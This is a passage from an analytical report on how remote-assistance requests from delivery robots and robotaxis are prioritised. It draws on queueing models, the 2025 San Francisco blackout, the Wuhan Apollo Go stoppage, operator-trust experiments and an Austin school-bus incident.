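Oz and colleagues prove that, with fixed ageing rates, the average wait of every class grows without limit as the load approaches the operator's full capacity. They recommend raising the urgent classes' ageing rates as the load rises, which in effect puts the lowest class back under strict priority. In one simulation, ageing kept all queues short at a load of 0.7. After a surge of low-priority patients raised the load to 0.999, every queue became long, and switching to strict priority shortened the queues for the more serious cases.

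That is sensible for a hospital that has put its patients in the right classes. It is less suitable for robots, because the lowest class would lose its protection when its requests wait longest and have the most time to become dangerous. Oz and colleagues note that hospitals, too, often have no automatic way to move a deteriorating patient to a higher class, so patients may have to seek attention themselves.

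Ageing also uses waiting time as a substitute for danger. All requests in a class age at the same rate, so an operator would answer a robot on a rail crossing only after every earlier request in its class, including those from robots in car parks. With r at 0.1, a routine request from the Coco robot would have had the same priority after 15 minutes as an urgent request that had waited 90 seconds. Delaying the start of ageing would protect urgent requests for longer, but Bilodeau and Stanford show that starting immediately is always better for certain waiting-time targets.

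### Deadlines

Triage software could instead give each request a deadline and always choose the earliest. If at least one order lets a single operator finish all the waiting requests on time, this order will too. This works because swapping two neighbouring requests to put the earlier deadline first never increases the maximum lateness of the pair.

The method can fail badly when some deadlines are impossible. Suppose four requests each take two minutes to resolve and are due within 1, 2, 4 and 6 minutes. The first deadline can't be met, and an operator who starts with that request finishes the four after 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, missing every deadline. Leaving it until last would let the operator meet the other three. The software therefore has to recognise when a deadline can't be met. It also has to consider severity, because late help may still be worth a great deal to an injured person.

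Urgent requests can also lose out, less obviously, when the software overestimates how long they can wait. A robot that will block a doorway in three minutes goes ahead of a car that another vehicle may hit in five. This does no harm if both estimates are right and the operator has time for both tasks. But if the car has only three minutes, the operator may spend most of them on the doorway.

A deadline also depends on what kind of help is possible. For the Coco robot, every useful deadline came before the train arrived. An operator who could still drive the robot needed only enough time to move it off the tracks. If it could not move and the nearest worker was 20 minutes away, the deadline for sending that worker had passed before the robot stopped. Asking the railway to stop the train could still have worked, but only if the driver heard in time. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot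 stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* reports that a train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop. At an assumed 70 mph, a train covers a kilometre in about 32 seconds, so the driver would need the warning at least that long before the train reached the robot.

### Location rules

A simpler approach would be to give top priority to any robot that stops on a rail crossing. The software would not need to estimate when the next train is due, and the request would not have to wait before its priority rose. Robots rarely stop on crossings, so the rule would add very few urgent requests.

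Broader rules lengthen the average wait in both classes. Suppose a rule for traffic lanes moved 15 of the 45 routine requests an hour into the urgent class. With the total load still at 0.95, the average urgent wait would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 minutes, and the average wait for the 30 remaining routine requests would rise from 23.8 to 34.5 minutes. Expanding the rules to cover every stop that might conceivably be dangerous would eventually put nearly all requests in the urgent class, where the average wait would be about 19 minutes.

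Local rules for delivery robots in South Florida mostly set time limits instead. Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), a draft from July, would prohibit robots from standing on a sidewalk for more than 10 minutes unless they are making a delivery. It also includes a location rule, a ban on stopping in crosswalks, but does not mention rail tracks. Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) reports that a November version extended the sidewalk limit to 30 minutes, with exceptions for deliveries and approved waiting areas. County commissioners were due to vote on it on November 17. Miami Today describes the same 30-minute limit in Miami Beach, and the Miami Herald reports that Coral Gables commissioners support one too.

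The thirty-minute limit is twice as long as the Coco robot reportedly stood on the tracks. The July draft also gives operators six hours to remove a broken robot after they learn of it. These limits are meant to keep sidewalks clear, and they show why a company should not use legal time limits to judge how urgent a request is.

That draft would also require robots to stop automatically if they lost their connection to the operator, except in a prohibited area at a prohibited time. It does not list rail tracks as a prohibited area, so a robot that lost its connection halfway over a rail crossing could comply by stopping on the tracks, creating the danger the rule is meant to prevent. A better rule would require the robot to finish crossing if it can, or not to start without a reliable connection, though neither requirement would help after a motor failure.

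Location rules also depend on an accurate map and position. NDTV mentions a Waymo car that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and one suggested explanation was that the line had been added recently. If a fleet's map lacks a new railway, a robot may be more likely to end up on the tracks, and the triage software may classify its stop there as ordinary. Small position errors can matter too, since a few metres may separate a robot on the tracks from one waiting safely beside them. Companies could avoid many of these problems by routing robots away from railways, but this would cut off some customers in a city where Coco's robots crossed the tracks several times a day.

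### Rescoring requests while they wait

Triage software can also rescore every waiting request at regular intervals. If it did this once a minute, it would take 30 seconds on average to detect that a request had become dangerous. At a load of 0.95, the request would then wait roughly another 1.2 minutes in the urgent class, instead of spending much of a 24-minute wait in the routine queue.

The main drawback of repeated checks is false alarms, which add up as they do in failure detectors. If each check wrongly promotes 0.5 percent of harmless requests and the checks are independent, a harmless request that waits 24 minutes has an 11 percent chance of being wrongly promoted (1 − 0.995²⁴). With 45 routine requests an hour, that is about five false promotions an hour on top of the 12 urgent requests. With the three-minute waits at a load of 0.70, it would be about one every two hours. False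 promotions therefore increase when operators are busiest.

Even so, five extra urgent requests an hour would add less than 10 seconds to the average urgent wait, whereas ageing at r = 0.1 adds over two minutes. Rescoring also directs the extra attention to requests whose circumstances seem to have changed.

Rescoring works only if the software receives new information. A robot with a dead motor on a rail crossing might send the same fault code every minute, and the software would calculate the same score every time. A train timetable would change the score, as would a bystander's call if someone linked it to the robot's request. The public record does not show whether Coco had any way to do this. If the robot loses its connection, rescoring its last message will keep producing the same low score, which may no longer reflect the danger. Triage software should therefore raise the score when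 updates stop, at least if the robot's last known position was dangerous.

### Scheduling for requests that get worse

The remedies so far respond to a wait, a deadline, a place or a change. Scheduling models with deterioration instead estimate how much worse each case will get if the operator handles another one first. The table compares three requests that each take two minutes to resolve and could cause equally serious harm.

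| Request (all figures assumed) | Minutes already waited | Chance of harm if answered now | Chance if answered 2 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car blocking a quiet lane | 12 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Robot stopped on a rail crossing | 1 | 2% | 9% |
| Car after a collision, ambulance on its way | 0 | 30% | 31% |

Ranking by waiting time puts the blocked lane first, and ranking by present danger puts the collision first. The operator does the most good by starting with the rail crossing, where a two-minute delay raises the chance of harm by 7 percentage points, from 2 to 9 percent. The same delay raises the chance of harm from the collision by 1 point, from 30 to 31 percent. The two chances add up to 33 percent if the operator answers the crossing first and 39 percent if the operator answers the collision first.

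Delaying routine requests also adds work if the problems get worse and then take longer to resolve. In the fleet with 45 routine requests an hour and a load of 0.95, if 5 percent of those requests get worse while they wait and then need three minutes instead of one, they add 4.5 minutes of work an hour. The load rises to 1.025, more than the operator can handle, so the queue keeps growing and the longer waits cause more requests to deteriorate. Strict priority can start this cycle while a dashboard's figures for urgent requests still look good, so answering a few routine requests early may protect urgent ones later.

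A rule that ranks requests only by the risk they add over the next two minutes can make bad choices. A battery that will fail in five minutes adds no risk in the next two, so the rule may keep postponing that request until too little time is left to help. A request that deteriorates slowly may also never be handled if new ones that deteriorate faster keep arriving. Software can look further ahead by comparing whole sequences of tasks, but then it has to predict more about each robot and about future requests.

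The estimates are the weakest part of the method. If the software assumed that the risk at the crossing would rise from 2 to only 2.5 percent, it would send the operator to the collision first. Engineers would also have to learn such rates from records that omit much of the danger because past help prevented accidents. For a few hazards, such as a railway with a published timetable or a battery with a known rate of drain, engineers can calculate how quickly the risk will grow without waiting for accidents.

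## Many robots asking at once

A power cut, a flood or a large crowd can make hundreds of robots ask for help within minutes. A low urgency score may be correct for each request, but together the stopped robots can block streets and delay ambulances. Triage software that scores every request separately will miss that danger.

### How a shared cause defeats a staffing plan

Simple staffing calculations, including the waiting-time formulas for routine requests, assume that requests arrive independently. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and each needs an operator 1 percent of the time, so that 8 need help on average. If their problems are independent, more than 17 cars need help at once less than 0.2 percent of the time, so 20 operators seem like enough.

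Now suppose each car usually needs help only 0.5 percent of the time, but for 1 percent of the year a shared event leaves half the cars needing help at once. The average is still about 8 cars needing help, so a manager who planned from it would hire the same 20 operators, and for about 88 hours a year those operators would have 400 cars to help.

The variance of the number of cars needing help shows the difference:

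variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cars, p is the chance that any one of them needs help at a given moment, and r is the correlation between two cars. When r is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2.8 cars. In the example with shared events, r is about 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 39 cars.

Doubling the fleet doubles the average number of cars needing help. If cars need help independently of one another, the standard deviation rises by only 41 percent, which is why large fleets can usually manage with fewer operators per car. If shared events make many cars need help at once, the standard deviation also doubles, and most of that advantage disappears. Waymo's plan to add operators more slowly than cars therefore depends on its cars not all needing help at the same time.

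### How stopped robots block one another

One stopped car on a two-lane street slows traffic, but a second stopped beside it closes the street. Software that scores each car alone would rate both as blocking one lane, although the second did far more harm.

The order in which an operator answers requests also affects how long robots stay stuck. Suppose six robotaxis are stuck in a line, each has asked for help, and each answer takes a minute. If the operator starts at the back, no car moves for six minutes. Starting at the front frees the first car after one minute, and the others may then no longer need an answer. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described such lines, saying "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first car doesn't know what to do.

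Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the December 2025 blackout. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. He also suspects that many companies sort and reassign requests poorly when there are too many, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. He says he is speculating about Waymo from what he has seen elsewhere in the industry.

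### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what followed to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before going, and they stay stopped until someone answers.

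This caused little trouble for about five hours. Then, around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual and operators fell behind. Some of the waiting cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to their depots. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive wrote to Lurie that "All locations are clear".

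Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It does not give the number of crossings that an operator had to confirm. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself.

Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation agency, of over 1,500 stalled ones. Waymo had only a little over half that many in the area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages. That figure still overstates the problem at dark signals because it includes stops for ordinary traffic. Waymo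 told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals in all.

A few cars did most of the known harm. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A request to confirm a dark signal would not have distinguished these cars from hundreds of others. The city knew where its emergency crews were stuck, but its dispatchers had trouble telling Waymo. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A 2024 California law requires such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds, but the requirement did not take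 effect until July 2026.

Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. This was therefore a common-cause failure, in which the blackout overloaded both the queue and the phone line from which operators could have learned which cars to move first.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports him, since Waymo had detected dark signals five hours before the surge and took another 55 minutes to suspend service. But the rule that made cars wait for confirmation also contributed. Waymo says it adopted the rule out of caution during its early deployment and that the rule worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for it.

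### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

According to Waymo's filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described more training for hotline staff and a triage-type system for operational problems.

City supervisors wanted firmer commitments. Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's dependence on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that the operators' location had made no difference and that the company could increase their number with demand. Another Waymo manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many staff the company had added for surges. He also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, although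 a Waymo car had entered one of those areas during the blackout and a firefighter had to deal with it.

Waymo first withheld its stoppage figures as trade secrets and later disclosed them, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. At the hearing, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those times, nobody outside the company can work out how much harm a faster response would have prevented.

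The changes did not prevent another jam on July 4, 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks show. Several ran out of battery, and traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them, according to The Star. Clearing the cars took two hours. In a letter reported by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie wrote that the manual overrides meant for public safety crews had reportedly not worked as designed.

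Waymo attributed the jam to several factors and pointed to other large events it had handled well. The new alert didn't help with this kind of problem because it counts requests about dark signals. An alert for any sudden cluster of stopped cars might have helped if someone had acted before traffic blocked the tow trucks.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody had been injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some riders called the police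 because they did not want to step into heavy traffic.

Riders' accounts of the help channel differ. According to FintecDaily金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one rider's screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the rider pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached a person who blamed a network fault and said the rider could get out. Other riders could not reach customer service for long periods, and their apps still showed the trip as normal, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions and describes a rider who was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours and could not get effective help through the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen.

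The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause. 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered an automatic stop. This would fit the evidence, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also considered a software flaw.

Wuhan's transport bureau said in early April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but it does not appear to have done so. By September 5, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or explained its corrections, although its cars began reappearing in outlying districts in August. China had meanwhile suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

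### A flood of requests or a lost connection

The stopped cars in the two cities looked much alike but may have needed different help. San Francisco's operators received more requests than they could answer. If Wuhan's cars lost their connection, they could not have used it to request help.

| | Flood of requests | Lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Triage queue | Grows quickly | May become shorter as more cars stop |
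| Earliest sign | Many similar requests | Many cars miss their regular status messages |
| Effect of more remote operators | Shorter waits | None for cars they can't reach |
| Help that can still work | Remote answers, or one message to many cars | Staff on the road, or instructions already stored in the car |

If software tracks only incoming requests, a fleet that has lost its connection may appear to be having unusually few problems. Companies can avoid this mistake by having every car send a short status message at regular intervals and raising an alarm when many cars miss theirs at the same time.

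The same event can cut some robots off and leave others waiting for help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cellular service failed during the blackout and that Waymo's cars lost contact with their base. Lost contact can't be the whole explanation, because a surge of requests did reach Waymo, but some cars may have lost their connection while others waited in the queue.

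In Wuhan, a system fault may have flooded the support lines with calls from riders. At least one SOS call got through quickly, so the fault did not disable every car's voice link. An SOS button is a useful backup only if it doesn't depend on the same modem, network and servers as the driving system, and only if enough people are available to answer.

### Detecting a cluster and answering it once

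Triage software can detect a flood of requests early by counting similar ones from one area. Suppose a district normally sends two requests about traffic signals every ten minutes. If requests are independent, the chance of eight or more in ten minutes is about 0.1 percent. An alert set at eight would give a false alarm about once every six days. During an outage that produced 60 requests in ten minutes, the eighth would arrive after just over a minute.

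Watching 50 such districts would produce about eight false alarms a day, still few enough for a supervisor to check. A bigger weakness is that counting requests cannot reveal when many robots fail in the same way without asking for help. When seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in one day, a request counter would have helped only if the cars had sent requests.

Once staff know the cause, they can answer many cars at once. Jain told the San Francisco hearing that Waymo could now inform its fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If 400 cars each needed a one-minute answer, 20 operators would take 20 minutes to reply to them all, while a single message to the fleet could answer them in about a minute.

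A shared answer can also spread a mistake. Suppose operators answer one in every 100 requests wrongly. If they answer 400 cars separately, they will make four mistakes on average. If one operator answers for all 400 at once, there is a 99 percent chance of no mistakes and a 1 percent chance of 400. The average is still four, but a very large failure is much more likely. The operator who misjudged the school bus in January sent one car past it. The same mistake in a message to the fleet could have sent many.

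Companies can limit this risk by having a second person check the message, sending it to a few cars first, and limiting where and for how long it applies. The cars also need to keep checking their surroundings. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

### More operators or fewer cars

If half of the 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once, Waymo's roughly 70 operators on duty would have had about six requests each, even with none from the rest of the fleet. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US vehicle safety regulator, says she wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

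Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each can drive for 10 minutes before it needs another confirmation, and 20 operators each answer one request a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average, so it drives for 10 minutes and stands still for 30.

| Response (all figures assumed) | Average time from request to answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 min | 600 of 800 |
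| Twice as many operators | 10 min | 400 of 800 |
| Half the cars taken off the road | 10 min | 200 of 400 |
| Each car asks a tenth as often | about 1 min | about 8 of 800 |

Doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stopped in the street. Taking cars off the road works better, as long as they can park without more help. Reducing the number of requests works best by far, so Waymo's most promising change is the ability to mark a blackout region. Marking a region would do little in an emergency that staff had not prepared the cars for, and extra operators would matter more then.

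California's legislature has considered rules for such surges. According to CalMatters, Senate Bill 1246 would require enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. That capacity is necessary, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be free to answer. The bill would also set standards for local incident technicians, who could reach cars that remote operators cannot move. It was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on August 19, 2026 (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

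### Whether a stopped car is safe

The cars in both cities stopped because their designers considered stopping safer than continuing without help. Smith disputes that a stop in a traffic lane should count as safe. For four years he has argued that J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 vehicle must reach that condition without human help, while a Level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a robotaxi is arguably Level 3 if it waits for an operator by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

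There are reasons to defend the stop. FintecDaily金融科技日报 cites someone in the industry who thought the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety self-check, and that stopping was deliberate, to protect people. Waymo likewise says its cars wait to avoid entering an intersection when they shouldn't. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without cellular service, and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. His argument supports giving cars more independence but doesn't show that a traffic lane was a good place to wait.

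Much of the disagreement comes from judging one car at a time. A single stopped car may be safer than one that guesses, because other drivers can usually go around it, but a hundred stopped cars can block the roads that ambulances need. If an answer is expected within ten seconds, a car can reasonably stay at the stop line, but if the queue is ten minutes long, it should cross with care or find somewhere to park. Companies could send cars the current waiting time to guide this choice, and a car that loses its connection should act as if no answer is coming.

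In China, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require the software in the car to handle the situation reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技. Pulling over is not always the right response, because an elevated road may have nowhere to park, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach the kerb.

An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and the cellular network and leave rubble where cars would otherwise park. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover losing communications at the same time as operators and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that Waymo's cars can handle an earthquake after the company's failure in a blackout.

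## What human operators catch and miss when software ranks their work

A bad ranking does no harm if the operator notices the mistake and helps the right robot. To do that, the operator has to see more than the request at the top of the queue and doubt the software when it is wrong. Laboratory experiments with deliberately faulty software show how its mistakes change the way people work. An incident in Austin shows that a person can also give the wrong help to a robot that asked in time.

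### Reliance and compliance

People depend on warning software in two ways, reliance and compliance, a distinction that *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) takes from earlier work by Meyer. Reliance means trusting that nothing is wrong while no alarm sounds, and getting on with other work. Compliance means trusting an alarm enough to drop other work as soon as it sounds. If software often misses faults, operators stop assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds, and spend time checking for themselves. If it often raises false alarms, they respond more slowly to all its alarms, including the real ones.

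A simple formula combines the two. Let d be the share of dangers that the software flags, c the chance that the operator acts on a flag in time, and s the chance that the operator notices an unflagged danger without help. The share of dangers caught is:

d × c + (1 − d) × s

Engineers can raise d by making the alarm threshold more sensitive, but the extra false alarms may lower c.

| Arrangement (all figures assumed) | Flagged (d) | Acted on (c) | Noticed without a flag (s) | Dangers caught |
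|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alarms, operator can watch the robots | 70% | 95% | 30% | 75.5% |
| Many alarms, operator can watch the robots | 90% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Few alarms, operator sees only requests | 70% | 95% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Many alarms, operator sees only requests | 90% | 70% | 0% | 63% |

In both arrangements, the more sensitive software flags more dangers, but the operator catches fewer. When operators see only requests, the more sensitive setting is better only if they still act on at least 74 percent of its flags.

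The last two rows resemble Tesla's arrangement, in which operators can't connect to a car at will, so distrusting the software's silence doesn't help them unless the company gives them another reason to look, such as random audits.

### Drone pilots with faulty alarms

Wickens and colleagues tested these predictions on 39 student pilots, each flying one simulated drone. The pilots had to fly to targets and report on them, look for small camouflaged objects along the way, and watch a set of gauges for system failures. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, and a pilot who missed it then got a red screen and a loud alarm.

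One group of pilots had no help with the gauges, and a second had an automatic alert that never made a mistake. The other two groups had alerts that made four mistakes each. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Wickens and colleagues call both alerts 60 percent reliable. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect, but not how often to expect it.

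| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Every group detected every failure when the pilots were not busy, but when they were inspecting a target or an object, both groups with faulty alerts did worse than the group with no alert.

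The false-alarm group did worst, even though its software announced nearly every failure. After an alert, these busy pilots took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert. They then spent about seven seconds longer checking that the failure was real.

Pilots whose software missed failures looked at the gauges within 4 seconds of an alert, so they still trusted its alarms. But they no longer trusted it to alert them to every failure, and they watched the gauges even more than the unaided pilots did, without detecting more failures. They also found the fewest camouflaged objects, although with so few pilots these differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

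Two earlier experiments by Dixon and Wickens, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found the same pattern. More misses by the automation reduced the attention pilots gave to their other tasks, and more false alarms reduced their response to failures.

Remote operators of a fleet would probably handle silent failures worse than these pilots did. When the alert missed a problem, the pilots could still check the gauges on their screen, but a remote operator who sees only requests has nothing to check. The group with the perfect alert may be the best comparison for operators whose software has worked well for months. Those pilots looked at the gauges less than half as much as unaided pilots did. Their alert never failed, so the experiment could not show how long they would have taken to notice its first miss.

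False alarms could also be a worse problem in a fleet than in the experiment. Most alerts in the experiment were real, even for the false-alarm group, but only about one alarm in seven was correct in the earlier example of a fleet that rarely fails. Operators of that fleet would have more reason to ignore an alarm than these pilots did. However, professional operators have more practice than student pilots, and each group in the experiment had only about ten people.

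### When software picks the next robot

An operator who trusts a ranking treats the requests at the bottom much as the pilots treated a quiet alarm. The operator has to look at those requests to correct the ranking, so the design of the queue display matters.

*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) compared two displays. In the study, 48 people with no experience of controlling robots used six robots to search a simulated office building for victims. Now and then a robot's controls lagged, its camera picture froze or its position on the map stopped updating. The operator then had to drive it by hand to its next waypoint.

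One display, an open queue, showed the state of all six robots and let the operator choose which to help. The other showed one faulty robot at a time, starting with the quickest to fix, and the operator had to deal with it before seeing the next. The software reported 90 percent of faults to half the participants and 50 percent to the other half, who had to discover the rest themselves. Twelve people worked with each combination of display and reporting rate for 15 minutes.

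Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, had already reported results from what appears to be the same experiment. When the software was more reliable, people resolved a larger share of the faults and attended to them sooner, although the more frequent alerts increased their workload. People with the less reliable software therefore did not fully make up for the alerts it failed to give, even though their screen showed a small camera picture from every robot.

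The two displays led to equivalent performance in the 2012 report. According to the fuller 2018 analysis, showing one robot at a time gave stable results on both tasks at either level of reliability. This is good evidence that people can work well with a queue they don't control, but weak evidence that they can correct a bad one. The software ranked robots by repair time, and its mistakes were unreported faults, not misjudged urgency. If one fault had been far more dangerous than the others but slow to fix, the single-robot display would have shown it last.

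Showing operators every request also has a drawback. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared an open queue with two displays that chose the robot for the operator, either in order of arrival or by the shortest job. Operators missed the fewest victims when the software served robots in order of arrival, and the most with the open queue. No alarm signaled a victim, so operators had to notice victims in the camera pictures. Choosing among robots may have taken attention away from those pictures. If so, an open queue makes it easier for operators to spot a misranked request but harder to spot a danger that no robot has reported.

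Even a good ranking may not help operators. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues analysed experiments in which software recommended which robot to attend to, using a strategy demonstrably better than people's own, yet performance did not improve. They had earlier suggested that people lose something when they no longer decide for themselves when to switch robots.

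Crandall (2011) gives a different reason for leaving the operator some choice. Small changes in the robots or their surroundings can cause a model to badly miscalculate where operators should direct their attention, so operators should be free to override its output. This argument is stronger for road fleets than for a laboratory search, because streets change more. But it holds only if operators have information the model lacks. An operator whose screen shows only a score and a fault code has little basis for choosing a different request.

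A company could compromise by sending operators to the top request while also displaying any waiting request whose severity the software rates with low confidence. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could do so by placing a request about a serious danger near the bottom of a queue and counting how many operators find it under each display.

### Stepping in without a request

Operators who can watch robots directly may catch a failure before any software reports it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to intervene. Twenty-seven participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could step in once per system by marking places for it to go. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics and five were experienced.

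In three of the tunnels the robot got visibly stuck, and human help generally let it explore more. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, who waited to see whether the robot would recover. The novices usually acted because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall, and their help was no better on average than leaving it alone.

In the other tunnel, the robot kept moving, but near the end it reached a junction and went back along a passage it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake, and the robot explored more by itself than it did with human help. It was still moving normally, so participants saw none of the usual signs of trouble. But the experiment's design may explain part of the result. Each run ended at the first intervention, so anyone who stepped in early never saw the mistake.

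Participants' confidence did not indicate who helped most. Among the 19 who rated it, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8, and the middle group 4.2.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues report that experienced people were more willing to step in unasked, but that expertise had no statistically significant effect on this preference. They conclude that a system needs both robot requests and interventions that operators start themselves. This is sensible, since a request can alert an inexperienced operator and an observant operator can catch what the robot overlooks. But the study supports it mainly with people's preferences rather than a count of dangers caught each way. The differences between groups are also less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat 108 interventions as independent when each person made four.

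Engineers can make silent failures easier for people to see by changing how healthy robots move. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) had 12 people supervise simulated vehicles crossing a screen full of obstacles. A vehicle had a 20 percent chance of failing to detect each obstacle, and it gave no warning when it failed. Supervisors had to tell from the vehicle's path whether to remove the obstacle, which lost them half as many points as a crash.

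Some vehicles turned away from obstacles only when they had to. This was safe, but until they turned they looked like vehicles that had detected nothing, and people removed an average of 12.5 obstacles per trial that the vehicles would have avoided. The average fell to 7.3 when vehicles turned at the point where their particular supervisor tended to become worried, and to 4.7 when they stayed well clear of every obstacle. If working robots always turn early, one that keeps going straight probably needs help.

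McPherson and colleagues analysed needless interventions, not how many real failures people caught, so the safety benefit is an inference. That benefit also depends on the supervisor being able to see the robots move.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB has published the exchange between car and operator for only one of the Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses in Austin. That car passed a bus on January 12, 2026, after an operator gave it a wrong answer.

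At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past in the next lane, and the operator answered "No". The car moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

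The car was right to stop at first. It then asked the operator only one question about a scene with children, lights and stop arms, and the answer removed its reason to wait. A "no" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that it is a school bus with its signals off, or that the operator could not see any signals. Driving on is reasonable in the first two cases, but in the third the car should wait. The NTSB does not say whether the operator could have chosen "can't tell".

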